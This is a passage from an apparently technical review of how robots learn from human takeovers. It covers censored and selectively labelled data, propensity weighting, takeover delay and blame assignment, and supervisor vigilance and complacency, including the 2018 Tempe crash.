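Training on recoveries alone reduced performance most on the tasks the recoveries came from. Each recovery began partway through a task, so the policy probably lost the ability to get that far.

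The comparison is partly confounded because the runs with earlier data also rescaled the robot's inputs and actions to fit the new dataset. Without rescaling, training on recoveries plus all earlier data reached 61.6%. The forgetting is therefore real, but most of the improvement over the starting policy depended on the rescaling. A program chose the moments, so the experiment shows the effects of narrow data but doesn't measure how narrow a person's choices are.

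Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, saw a milder version of the problem on a real two-armed robot with human operators. They trained one policy on equal parts of demonstrations and interventions, and it did worse than the policy they started from on two of three tasks. Their training mix left out the robot's own steps, which Sirius's included.

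Coverage also depends on when the operator takes over and hands back control. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TimelyDAgger* that an early takeover records a long stretch of behaviour the policy has already mastered, while a late one can miss part of what the policy needs to learn. According to *AutoIntervene* (2026), operators who keep control after the robot has recovered dilute the correction in the same way as an early takeover.

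### Censoring

Suppose the robot attempts 100 risky manoeuvres, such as squeezing past a pram, and 10 of them would end in a collision if nobody stepped in. The supervisor stops 60, including 9 of those 10. The log contains 60 stops, 39 safe manoeuvres and one collision.

An algorithm that treats every stop as a failure counts 61 failures, made up of the 60 stopped manoeuvres and the one collision that happened, when the true total is 10. Only 9 of the 60 stops (15%) prevented a collision. An algorithm that ignores the stopped manoeuvres underestimates the risk, at 2.5% (one collision in 40 attempts) instead of 10%. Without further assumptions, the log shows only that there would have been between 1 and 61 collisions if nobody had stepped in.

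The other 51 stops may not be mistakes. The supervisor may dislike near misses, or may reasonably refuse to risk hitting a pram. The stops are evidence of what she objects to, but a designer who wants to know how often the robot crashes can't count them as crashes.

Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) explains it using small loans. The lender learned whether an applicant would repay only if a loan officer approved the application. The lender could therefore check a stricter computer program against the records, but not a program that would have approved people the officers had turned down. Similarly, the robot's log is more useful for testing a more cautious policy than a bolder one.

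Fang and colleagues treat the outcome before a takeover as unknown. If an operator steps in, only what the robot does after the last intervention counts as its own success or failure. This avoids crediting the robot's earlier mistake with the operator's successful rescue, but it can also make the robot look safer than it is. Suppose a policy would fail in 60 of 100 runs, and the operator rescues 30 of those by finishing the task herself. The remaining runs contain 40 successes and 30 failures, which gives a failure rate of 43% instead of 60%. The full method raised success rates on the three tasks from 36%, 44% and 12% to 60%, 78% and 22% in the first phase of training. But it changed several things at once, so these results don't show how much the treatment of takeovers contributed.

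Zhao and colleagues, like the designers of PVP, calculate what the policy would do after the person has taken over, but they use the results to time later requests for help. A request probably came too early if the expert's first actions match the policy's, and too late if she begins by undoing the robot's last movement. But as *Robotic Data Inoculation* (2026) notes, once a person has control, the robot may quickly leave the states that its own policy would have led to. The calculations then show what the policy would do in the states she reaches, not whether she prevented a collision. Developers of automated cars try to find that out by replaying disengagements in simulation.

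### Data that are missing for a reason

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when a statistician may ignore the process that causes data to go missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the three categories that grew out of this work, and each has a counterpart in the robot's log:

- Data are *missing completely at random* if every case has the same chance of going missing. This would be true if a faulty radio link halted the robot now and then, whatever it was doing.
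- Data are *missing at random* if the chance is the same for all cases that look alike in the records. This would be true if the supervisor's stops depended only on kerb height and rain, and the log contained both.
- Data are *missing not at random* if the chance still varies for reasons outside the records. This would be true if she stopped the robot because she heard a child behind the gate and the robot has no microphone.

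The pram example belongs to the third category. The supervisor stops 90% of the manoeuvres that would end in a collision and 57% of the others, so whether an outcome is missing depends on the outcome itself.

A *selection model* deals with this by combining a model of the outcomes with a model of how they go missing. If the supervisor catches 90% of coming collisions, the one she missed implies about 10 in all. If she catches 80%, it implies about 5, and if she catches 95%, about 20. All three rates fit the log equally well, because a different rate of needless stops can account for the difference. The usual advice is to find out more about why the data are missing, or to report how the answer changes under different assumptions.

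Rubin's conditions for Bayesian inference also require the process behind the gaps in the data to be "distinct" from the quantity of interest, which roughly means that learning about one must not reveal anything about the other. A supervisor's takeovers fail this test when the quantity of interest is her reward, because her reward partly determines when she takes over. An algorithm that copied her corrections and ignored their timing would therefore discard evidence even if the data were missing at random. An intervention rule like the one in *MILE* can supply the part of a selection model that describes which data are missing.

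### Feedback

Training changes which situations the robot gets into and may raise the supervisor's standards. If her takeover rate at bicycles rises from 20% to 40% as a result, a hundred bicycles will produce 40 corrections. Applying last round's weight of 5 would then count them as 200 bicycles instead of 100.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, measured part of this effect in simulation. Three scripted users took turns correcting a robot that carried an object through one of two gaps in a wall. The researchers then reran the whole process without one of the users and compared the corrections the other two gave.

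The effect was small with takeovers. The remaining users stepped in about equally often, but the mix of their reasons, such as the wrong gap or too much speed, shifted by 5.5 percentage points more than chance would explain. They also stepped in at slightly different places, though this difference disappeared when each user finished all their sessions before the next one began. These users were programs with fixed preferences, so the effect may be larger for real people, whose standards can also change.

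Feedback matters more when people only nudge the robot. In Pathak and Krishna's model, the recorded action is

(1 − α) × robot's action + α × user's preferred action

where α is the strength of the nudge. Suppose the robot is about to steer at 0 degrees, the supervisor wants 20, and α is 0.3. The log then records 6 degrees. If an earlier user had taught the robot to steer at −10, the same supervisor with the same wishes would leave a record of −1, on the other side of straight ahead.

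The researchers tried to remove one user's influence by repeating everyone else's training sessions in their original order. This worked for takeovers, but not for nudges with α between 0.2 and 0.6. For weak nudges, they also recalculated the corrections using each user's true preferred action, which no real operator would know. This brought the robot's actions hardly any closer to those of a robot that had never met the removed user. That user had changed which situations the others saw, and the log contained no corrections for situations that had never come up.

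### Keeping the robot's own data

The simplest way to protect against forgetting is to keep the robot's uninterrupted behaviour in the training data, as IWR does. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), training on new expert demonstrations alone cut success on earlier tasks from 90.8% to 16.6%, with success on six of them falling to zero. Mixing in recordings of the robot's own runs made the drop smaller.

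This remedy assumes that the old behaviour is worth keeping. In one of Pathak and Krishna's tests, a robot had learned a harmful user's preference for one gap, while all the remaining users preferred the other. At first the robot chose the harmful user's gap 66 percentage points more often than a robot that had never received that user's corrections. After eight further rounds of training the difference was still 10 points, because each round reused the old corrections. Deleting those corrections reduced it to 1 point.

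Karli and Fitzgerald also tested ways to protect old skills without old data. Very small training steps gave 62.8% success, and a penalty on changing the parts of the network that had mattered most for earlier behaviour gave 61.4%. Both prevented most of the forgetting, but the policy learned little from the recoveries. Replaying earlier data from just the ten tasks gave 68.6%, close to the result with the full dataset, so a designer may not need to store everything. But the stored data must cover whatever the robot should remember, and it doesn't show what would have happened after a takeover.

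### Propensity weighting

The weights of 1.25 and 5 are an example of *propensity weighting*. A propensity is the probability that a case enters the data, which here is the probability of a takeover. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which a related problem has a single answer. The data must be missing at random given the records, and every kind of case must have some chance of being labeled. If either condition fails, the data may support only a range of answers.

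The second condition fails at the garden gates. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that such failures are common, because people decide some cases the same way every time. A model has to extrapolate to those cases, and its guesses may be wrong.

The first condition may not hold for the bicycles. If the supervisor takes over only when the robot approaches a bicycle too fast, her 20 corrections are mostly hard braking. A weight of 5 makes them stand for 100 approaches, 80 of which needed no braking, so a policy that copied the weighted data might brake hard at every bicycle. The weights correct for how often each situation appears, but not for which cases within it led the supervisor to take over.

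Weighting also makes the data less precise. A common measure of the *effective sample size* is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the kerbs and bicycles this is 200² / 625 = 64, so the 100 weighted corrections are about as informative as 64 unweighted ones. If the supervisor took over at only 1% of bicycles, each of those corrections would have a weight of 100, so one slip of the joystick could dominate what the robot learned.

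Designers usually have to estimate the propensities with a model, which may be wrong. Weighting can then leave much of the bias in place, as an example from language-model testing shows. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. Counting only the questions that the model answered correctly raised the measured rate from 50.7% to about 58%. Weights that accounted for the number of reasoning steps removed 23% of this gap, and a more flexible version removed 34%. The researchers could check the weighted figure against the full data, which a designer with only a log of takeovers can't do.

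### Random audits and errors left to run

A designer can also collect some of the missing data through a *random audit*, in which a reviewer judges a random sample of the recordings where nobody stepped in. With a 10% sample, the reviewer would see on average 2 of the 20 uninterrupted kerbs, 8 of the 80 uninterrupted bicycles and 10 of the 100 gates. Each reviewed case represents ten, and the designer now has some evidence about the gates.

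The main advantage is that the designer sets the 10% and doesn't have to estimate it. *Affordable Uplift* (2019) makes this point about experiments on customers, where hidden factors and badly specified models can't distort the selection probabilities if the experimenter controls them. The audit assumes that the reviewer can recognise bad behaviour from the recording, and it takes up the reviewer's time. It is also slow to find rare problems. A fault at one gate in 1,000 would turn up in a 10% audit about once every 10,000 gates.

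Auditing uninterrupted behaviour can't show what a stopped robot would have done. To find that out, the designer has to let the robot continue after some of the stops. Suppose the software ignores a random tenth of the supervisor's stops. Out of 600 stops like those in the pram example, 60 manoeuvres would continue and about 9 would end in a collision. The designer would learn that roughly 15% of the stops were needed, give or take 5 percentage points. Nine collisions may be acceptable in a simulator or with padded boxes, but not with prams.

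Letting only harmless errors run is safer, but it provides little information about the dangerous ones, which again have no chance of entering the data. The choice of which errors to let run also has to be random. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, operators rescued about half of the failing runs and left the rest to fail. If operators tended to rescue the runs that were easiest to save, the recorded failures would be worse than typical ones.

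### Several supervisors

Some supervisors step in less often than others, and a designer can use this difference to narrow the estimate of how many manoeuvres would end in a collision without intervention. Suppose a more lenient supervisor watches 100 comparable manoeuvres and stops 20, including 7 of the 10 that would end in a collision. The other 80 produce 3 collisions and 77 safe outcomes. The designer doesn't know how the 20 stopped manoeuvres would have ended, so the true number must lie between 3 and 23. With the stricter supervisor alone, the range was 1 to 61, but there were two fewer collisions.

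D'Amour describes how a randomised trial of two human decision systems can supply such ranges for a computer program that is not yet in charge. The best range can combine successes from one system with failures from the other. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the same kind of variation without a formal trial, assuming that chance largely determines who handles which case. A designer who gave the strict supervisor all the rainy shifts would violate that assumption. Adding more supervisors also doesn't help if all of them ignore garden gates.

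These methods also assume that one case doesn't affect the outcome of another, which is false if the robot learns from the first supervisor before the second one starts. Pathak and Krishna avoided this in a control experiment by having every user correct the same frozen policy, so that nobody's corrections depended on anyone else's. But the corrections then cover only the original policy's mistakes, not the new ones the robot makes after training.

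## Takeover delay and which action to blame

A supervisor needs time to notice a problem and act on it, so the robot's last action before a takeover is often not the one she objected to. The best measurements of this delay come from research on automated cars. *Takeover time* is the time from a critical event, or an alert asking the driver to take over, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press.

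### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average takeover times, each from a different experimental condition, across 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 and a standard deviation of 1.45. The slowest drivers were responding to an alert that gave them a 60-second countdown. Takeover times also vary between drivers in the same condition. In one simulator study reviewed in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), young drivers in light traffic took 2.58 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.97.

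Many of the pooled studies compared two conditions directly:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| An alert instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual alert | −1.41 s |
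| Being able to anticipate the alert | −0.54 s |

The last two rows are less certain, because each comparison comes from five studies or fewer.

Drivers also took longer to take over when the situation was less urgent. Across all the studies, takeover time averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to respond. For a learning algorithm, the delay may therefore be longest when the driver's objection is mild.

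These figures cover only takeovers with an identifiable cue. The researchers excluded studies in which an obstacle came into view some seconds before the alert, because nobody could tell which of the two the driver had responded to. The same uncertainty arises whenever a supervisor steps in unprompted. She may be reacting to a wobble, to the kerb coming into view or to a slow build-up of both, so her delay has no clear starting point. It could be longer than a driver's because no alert draws her attention, or shorter because her hand is already on the joystick.

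Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, which may exaggerate the delay because a crash hurts nobody and drivers may feel less need to hurry. The studies also leave out people who never responded, which biases the averages downward. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, but drivers in manufacturers' tests are usually trained to watch the road, so they aren't directly comparable with drivers in the simulator studies.

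Liang and colleagues' review of 100 articles is mainly about the *time budget*, the time between the alert and the point where the automation reaches its limit. Researchers often use 7 seconds, and their recommendations range from 5 to 15. In ten studies with usable figures, the recommended budget exceeded the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds by 6 seconds. That margin partly reflects which budgets the researchers tested, since in eight of the ten studies they recommended the longest one they had tried or a longer one. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that results improve as the budget grows and then gradually worsen, because drivers may mistake a very early alert for a false alarm. They leave this curve for future experiments to measure.

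### The same video, a different moment

People are inconsistent about when they intervene, which makes their delay harder to correct than a constant one would be. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of a robot arm failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions shifted by over 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second. For one operator, 13% shifted by more than 100 frames (over 3.3 seconds).

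The operators only had to watch and mark, so the time it takes to reach for the controls can't explain these shifts. Memory might explain some of them, because from the second viewing onwards the operators could know a failure was coming. Even so, the study suggests that subtracting one fixed delay from every takeover would often give the wrong moment.

### Twenty-five steps

Suppose the delivery robot chooses an action 10 times a second. It turns off the pavement into the road, and the supervisor takes over 2.5 seconds later. The log contains 25 steps between the turn and the takeover in which the robot only rolled straight ahead.

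An algorithm could mark a fixed window of steps before the takeover as bad, as Expert Intervention Learning does. A 15-step window would miss the turn and contain only harmless steps. A 40-step window would include the turn, along with the 25 steps after it and the 14 before it. If robot supervisors resembled the drivers in the meta-analysis, the right length would be about 22 steps for an urgent error and 40 for a mild one. Iavorskaia and colleagues penalize three steps at seven steps a second, which covers less than half a second. They apply smaller penalties to steps further from the takeover because they are less sure that those steps contributed to it.

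The alternative is to penalise only the last step, as RLIF does, and let temporal-difference learning carry the penalty back. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, 78% of the penalty (0.99²⁵) reaches the turn, 25 steps earlier. With 0.97, which GAINS uses, as do Iavorskaia and colleagues, 47% reaches it, and with 0.9 only 7% does.

At first sight this still puts most of the blame on the last step, where the value is lowest. But a robot chooses between actions in the same state, so what matters is how much better it could have done at each step. Suppose that once the supervisor has seen the turn, she will take over whatever the robot does next. With γ at 0.99 and a penalty of −1, the exact values are:

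| Step | Action the robot took | Best alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps before the turn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The turn | −0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Ten steps after the turn | −0.86 | −0.86 | 0 |
| Last step before the takeover | −1 | −1 | 0 |

All the blame falls on the turn, because only there would another action have avoided the takeover. The method needs no window and works for any length of delay. Pronovost and colleagues similarly point out that an action that never triggers a stop itself can still be unacceptable if it leads to states where a stop is unavoidable.

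The exact values also depend on what the supervisor would have accepted. If she would have left the robot alone had it turned back within a second, the takeover was still avoidable after the turn. Under values that assume the best possible behaviour afterwards, the blame would then fall on the robot's failure to turn back at the last chance, and none would fall on the turn itself.

### Why limited data spoil the calculation

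A real algorithm has to estimate these values from a few dozen takeovers. It may have no data on what happens when the robot stays on the pavement at that spot, because the robot always turned there. It also can't detect that the supervisor has already decided to act. If the robot sometimes crosses the same stretch of road with her approval, the algorithm can't distinguish the two situations, and its estimate averages them.

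Coincidences are another problem. Suppose the robot wobbles left or right at random on each of the 25 steps after the turn. In three takeovers, about six of those steps would have the same wobble every time by chance. An algorithm with little other data from that stretch of road could blame those wobbles for the takeovers. With ten takeovers, the chance that any step would have the same wobble every time is only about 5%.

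Pronovost and colleagues tested delay in simulation by triggering each stop a fixed number of steps after the robot met the condition for it. RLIF's performance deteriorated, while RIFT's held up, probably because its prior policy already contained much of the information that the delayed stops obscured. The test was mild because the delay was fixed, whereas the operators in the *GAINS* videos showed that human delays vary.

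Some errors, such as the stalled progress that Teegavarapu and colleagues observed before takeovers, can't be traced to a single step. The method in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) therefore assigns blame to a segment of the episode. A model trained on 20 demonstrations estimates the robot's progress throughout the episode. The segment starts at the last point before the takeover where progress went wrong. It ends when progress starts rising steadily again, or just before the takeover if that never happens. This method adapts to the length of the delay, but it can't detect an objection to something that didn't slow the task down, such as passing too close to a pram.

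### Asking how late the takeover was

Delay also makes the corrections themselves less useful, because a late one shows the robot how to recover from an error but not how to avoid it. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) measured this effect by training HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data from a simulated expert. A simulated humanoid robot scored 4,165 when the expert's delays were short, 3,714 when they were average and 3,343 when they were long.

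They ask the supervisor to rate each takeover, since she usually knows afterwards how late she was. The ratings run from 1, for a minor mistake by the robot, to 4, for a takeover too late to prevent a crash. The algorithm then compares 30-step segments of driving. A segment that ended in a takeover must have a higher total cost than one that didn't, provided that she was at least as tolerant during the first as during the second. If she was less tolerant during the first, the algorithm can't infer which segment was worse, because she might have let something worse pass in the second. The algorithm learns a cost for each step from many such comparisons and trains the policy to avoid high-cost steps.

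Zhu and colleagues tested this method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), in a driving simulator with human supervisors. These are the results for a busy four-lane motorway:

| Method | Distance travelled | Runs that ended in a crash or off the road |
|---|---|---|
| EIL | 130 | 100% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% |
| LfDI | 928 | 34% |
| LfDI with inaccurate ratings | 706 | 58% |
| LfDI without extra unsupervised runs | 833 | 50% |
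| LfDI without the noise loss | 381 | 99% |

For EIL, the researchers tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. Labeling every step outside the 5-step window as good worked poorly, as did labeling every step inside the 30-step window as bad. The version in the table labels only the steps outside the 30-step window as good.

The noise loss in the last row is a separate part of the training that adds random errors to the expert's actions and trains the cost function to rate them by their size. Without it, the ratings didn't help, and with the noise loss alone, 84% of runs ended early. The ratings therefore seem useful only when the algorithm already has another rough measure of bad driving. LfDI's lead was also much smaller at a junction, where it completed about as many runs as HG-DAgger and 40% of its runs ended early, compared with 45% for HG-DAgger.

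In these experiments, the supervisor sometimes saw a mistake developing and delayed taking over to see whether the car would recover. At other times she took over too late to prevent a crash. An algorithm that assigned the outcome to the whole run would then penalise her braking for a crash that was already unavoidable. Fang and colleagues avoid this by never labelling the person's own steps with the outcome.

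### Learning a range of outcomes

Like RLIF, GAINS puts a penalty of −1 on the step before a takeover, without trying to find the error or estimate the delay. It also adds a reward of 10 for completing the task. An ordinary critic estimates only an action's average *return*, or total discounted reward. When a supervisor is inconsistent, the same action sometimes leads to a takeover and sometimes to a success, and the average doesn't show this variation. Unlike RLIF, GAINS therefore estimates 25 *quantiles* of the return, such as the value that only the worst 10% of outcomes fall below.

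The robot draws several candidate actions from its policy and picks the one with the highest average over the lower quantiles. Suppose one route to the customer returns 10 on 80% of trips and −1 on the rest, while a second route always returns 7. The first route has the higher overall average, 7.8, but it averages only 5.6 over the worst half of its outcomes, so a robot that considers only that half takes the second route. If the robot considered the worst 90% of outcomes, it would take the first route, which would average 7.6.

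Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested GAINS in four simulated tasks in which people decided when to intervene and a trained program supplied the corrections. GAINS reached 94% success at arranging boxes, which they report as a 44% improvement over RLIF, even though they gave RLIF the same task reward. On two easier tasks, a method that relies more on copying the corrections did equally well, probably because the program's corrections were reliable. On real robot arms, GAINS learned to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug with over 90% success in 35 to 60 minutes.

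When the robot sampled its actions directly instead of using the lower quantiles, success at arranging boxes fell by 13.4% and there were 28 more safety violations. The largest drop, 30.7%, came from removing a change to the loss function that lets the large success reward spread faster. That change has little to do with human timing. Returns would vary in these tasks even under a perfectly consistent supervisor, because attempts sometimes fail. The results support cautious choices under uncertain returns, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from handling inconsistent takeovers.

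Caution can also lead to the wrong choice when takeovers are mistaken. If the delivery robot's supervisor likes the first route but needlessly grabs the joystick on one trip in five, the lower quantiles look as bad as if she objected to the route, so the robot gives it up even though she prefers it.

### Takeovers that come before any error

A supervisor may also act early. Suppose the delivery robot is on the pavement, three metres from the kerb, and she takes the joystick because she expects it to drive straight over. The robot has done nothing wrong yet, so a penalty on the last steps before the takeover punishes an ordinary approach to the kerb, which the robot also needs to reach the ramp. Shifting the penalty back by 2.5 seconds makes this worse, because it then applies to steps even further from the action she wanted to prevent.

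She objected to an action the robot hadn't taken. PVP and PHIL can partly recover that action, because they calculate what the policy would have done after she took control. If the policy was about to cross the kerb, that plan should get the blame, but if it was about to turn to the ramp, her forecast was wrong and the robot shouldn't be penalized. A log of stops without the policy's later proposals can't distinguish these cases. Zhu and colleagues' rating scale can't either, because even its lowest level applies only after the robot has made a minor mistake.

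Early takeovers are often deliberate, as when Iavorskaia and colleagues' operators stepped in because they expected a failure. Under the operator guidelines in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the operator responds to a severe deviation by letting the robot explore until the episode times out. If the robot fails five episodes in a row, the operator controls the entire next episode as a demonstration. That takeover begins before the robot has acted in that episode, so the errors that prompted it are in earlier episodes, where the log shows no intervention.

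## Vigilance and what it does to the evidence

Correcting for delay works only if the supervisor eventually notices the problem. If her mind has wandered, she may never notice it, and the log looks the same as if she had watched closely and been satisfied.

### Mackworth's clock

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his best-known test, military personnel watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial in single steps and had to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. This decline in detecting rare events during a long watch is called the *vigilance decrement*.

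*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on how people's performance declines during long periods of monitoring. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling the delivery robot's supervisor to concentrate is therefore unlikely to make her log more reliable.

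Psychologists disagree about what changes in the watcher. She may get worse at telling targets from non-targets (a loss of *sensitivity*), want to be surer before she responds (a stricter *criterion*), or stop attending for a while, by looking away or daydreaming. A 1995 meta-analysis found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions. Klein and Feltmate note two reasons for doubt. Many of the experiments produced few false alarms, which makes sensitivity hard to estimate. Also, someone who isn't attending gives neither correct responses nor false alarms, which in the data looks much like a stricter criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity.

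### Complacency

People also watch a machine less closely when it seems to be working well, which researchers call *complacency*. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial control rooms and cockpits. Engineers automate a process because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge argued that nobody can watch effectively for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to detect them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

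Operators who only watch also lose their skill at the controls. An algorithm that learns from their takeovers gets fewer of them, and each one is a poorer demonstration.

Bainbridge's paper reports no experiment. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested 40 people in a flight simulation for *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Over four half-hour sessions, the participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than people with alternating reliability.

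When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. So complacency may depend on having other tasks. A supervisor who only watches one delivery robot could provide much better evidence than one who also answers customers' messages.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

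The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The system relied on the operator to intervene in an emergency. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, including about five of the last six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding.

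An algorithm that labels uninterrupted driving as good enough would count most of the operator's trip as driving she approved of, though no person would conclude that she did. Earlier that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Nothing went wrong that time, so a log of interventions would include those 26.5 seconds as driving she seemed to accept.

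She knew the route well, having completed it 73 times in automated mode. Other operators broke the rules too. Uber rarely reviewed video from its operator-facing cameras, but it caught 18 operators violating its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of complacency. But she chose to watch a show, while Mackworth measured a decline in vigilance among people whose only task was monitoring.

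### Evidence from roads and workplaces

Many ordinary cars now have *partial automation*, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, compared periods when the automation was on with periods when it was available but off, in four sets of recordings of everyday driving. Drivers did things other than driving more often, and for a larger share of the time, when the automation was on. They may have switched it on mainly when the road was easy, which could account for some of the difference.

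Drivers can also become more distracted as they gain experience with automation. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 drivers for four weeks as they used a system called Pilot Assist. In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel with the system on than when driving manually. This behaviour was more likely than in the first two weeks in two of the three groups, and was common from the start in the third.

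In contrast, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) found that partial automation increased drivers' mental workload in its driving experiment. The researchers suggest that drivers may have been paying more attention to the road. But workload is an indirect measure of attention to the road, because a driver can be mentally busy with something else. People may also drive more carefully in a formal test than on their way to work.

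There is less evidence from outside the laboratory on whether people get worse at watching even when they keep trying. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but only four in real workplaces. Two of these four tested radar operators and had conflicting results. In one, detection declined after 30 minutes for operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes for those searching for aircraft, but the report gives few details of its methods. The other mixed simulated aircraft into live air traffic data and found no decline among 16 operators.

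Sharpe and Smith (2024), in *Influence of Vigilance Performance on Lifeguard Gaze Behaviour*, did find that lifeguards got worse at detecting drowning incidents over a long test. This happened at every level of experience, although the more experienced lifeguards kept up their performance for longer. Because this was a test rather than a shift at a pool, it doesn't settle the question either.

There is better evidence that people turn to other things while a machine is in control than that a conscientious watcher's attention fails after half an hour. Either would make a lack of intervention less informative about what the person prefers.

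### What a silence is worth

In the stop-button example, an attentive supervisor stops a harmful plan with probability 0.95 and a fine one with probability 0.27, and the two kinds of plan are equally likely beforehand. Suppose she is watching with probability a, whatever the plan, and never presses the button by accident. Then

P(no stop | harmful) = (1 − a) + a × 0.05

P(no stop | fine) = (1 − a) + a × 0.73

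If she is watching half the time, these probabilities are 0.525 and 0.865. One silence then lowers the probability of harm from 50% to 38%, compared with 6% if she were always watching. A stop still raises it from 50% to 78%, because her inattention halves both stop probabilities and leaves their ratio unchanged.

Suppose the robot makes the same crossing ten times in a session, so its ten plans are either all harmful or all fine. While she is watching, she makes each decision independently. The table gives the probability of harm after a run of silences. In the middle column, she has a separate 50% chance of watching each crossing. In the last column, she has a 50% chance of watching the whole session and otherwise misses all of it.

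| Silences in a row | Always watching | Separate lapses | One lapse lasts the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 27% | 40% |
| 5 | almost 0% | 8% | 45% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 0.7% | 49% |

In the last column, the probability of harm rises again with further silences. An attentive supervisor lets a fine plan continue 73% of the time, so she would let it continue ten times in a row only 4% of the time. After ten silences there is a 98% chance that she wasn't watching, in which case her silence carries no information about the plan.

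The return towards 50% depends on her stopping fine plans fairly often. If she never did, ten silences would lower the probability of harm to 33%, and more silences could not lower it further. For such a supervisor, an algorithm that treated each lapse as independent would calculate 0.2%.

These figures also assume that she is either fully attentive or not watching at all. If a long shift made her criterion stricter instead, the effect might resemble the earlier case where stopping took effort, in which a stop raised the probability of harm to 94% and silence lowered it to 22%. If she lost sensitivity, the effect might resemble halving β, which gave 68% and 23%. Silence becomes weaker evidence under all three explanations. A stop late in the shift, however, could be just as strong as one at the start if she sometimes isn't watching, stronger if her criterion is stricter, or weaker if she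 has lost sensitivity.

### Why a better robot is harder to supervise

As a robot improves, its supervisor has fewer mistakes to respond to. Watching attentively becomes harder, and her silence becomes weaker evidence about the mistakes that remain.

Suppose a new delivery robot makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 crossings and its supervisor catches 90 of them. A year later it makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 crossings and she catches 4. Her interventions have fallen by a factor of more than 20, but the robot's mistakes have fallen only by a factor of 10, so counting interventions overstates its improvement. The share of mistakes she misses has risen from 10% to 60%. The robot has still behaved well in most of the crossings where she doesn't intervene, but only because it now makes so few mistakes.

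Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment that supports part of this argument. Every two seconds, people saw a row of six discs and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The researchers varied how often this happened, from 2% to 36% of displays. When targets were rarer, people detected a smaller share of them, and their criterion for reporting one tightened more over the session.

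Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment is weaker support, because it compared constant with changing reliability rather than good automation with bad. In Wang and colleagues' study of a robot arm sorting shapes, people overlooked a smaller share of the competent robot's failures than of the incompetent one's. But even the competent robot would have failed in a quarter of its trials, so its supervisors had plenty to do. The paradox probably applies mainly to machines that rarely fail. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

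### Shorter shifts and attention monitoring

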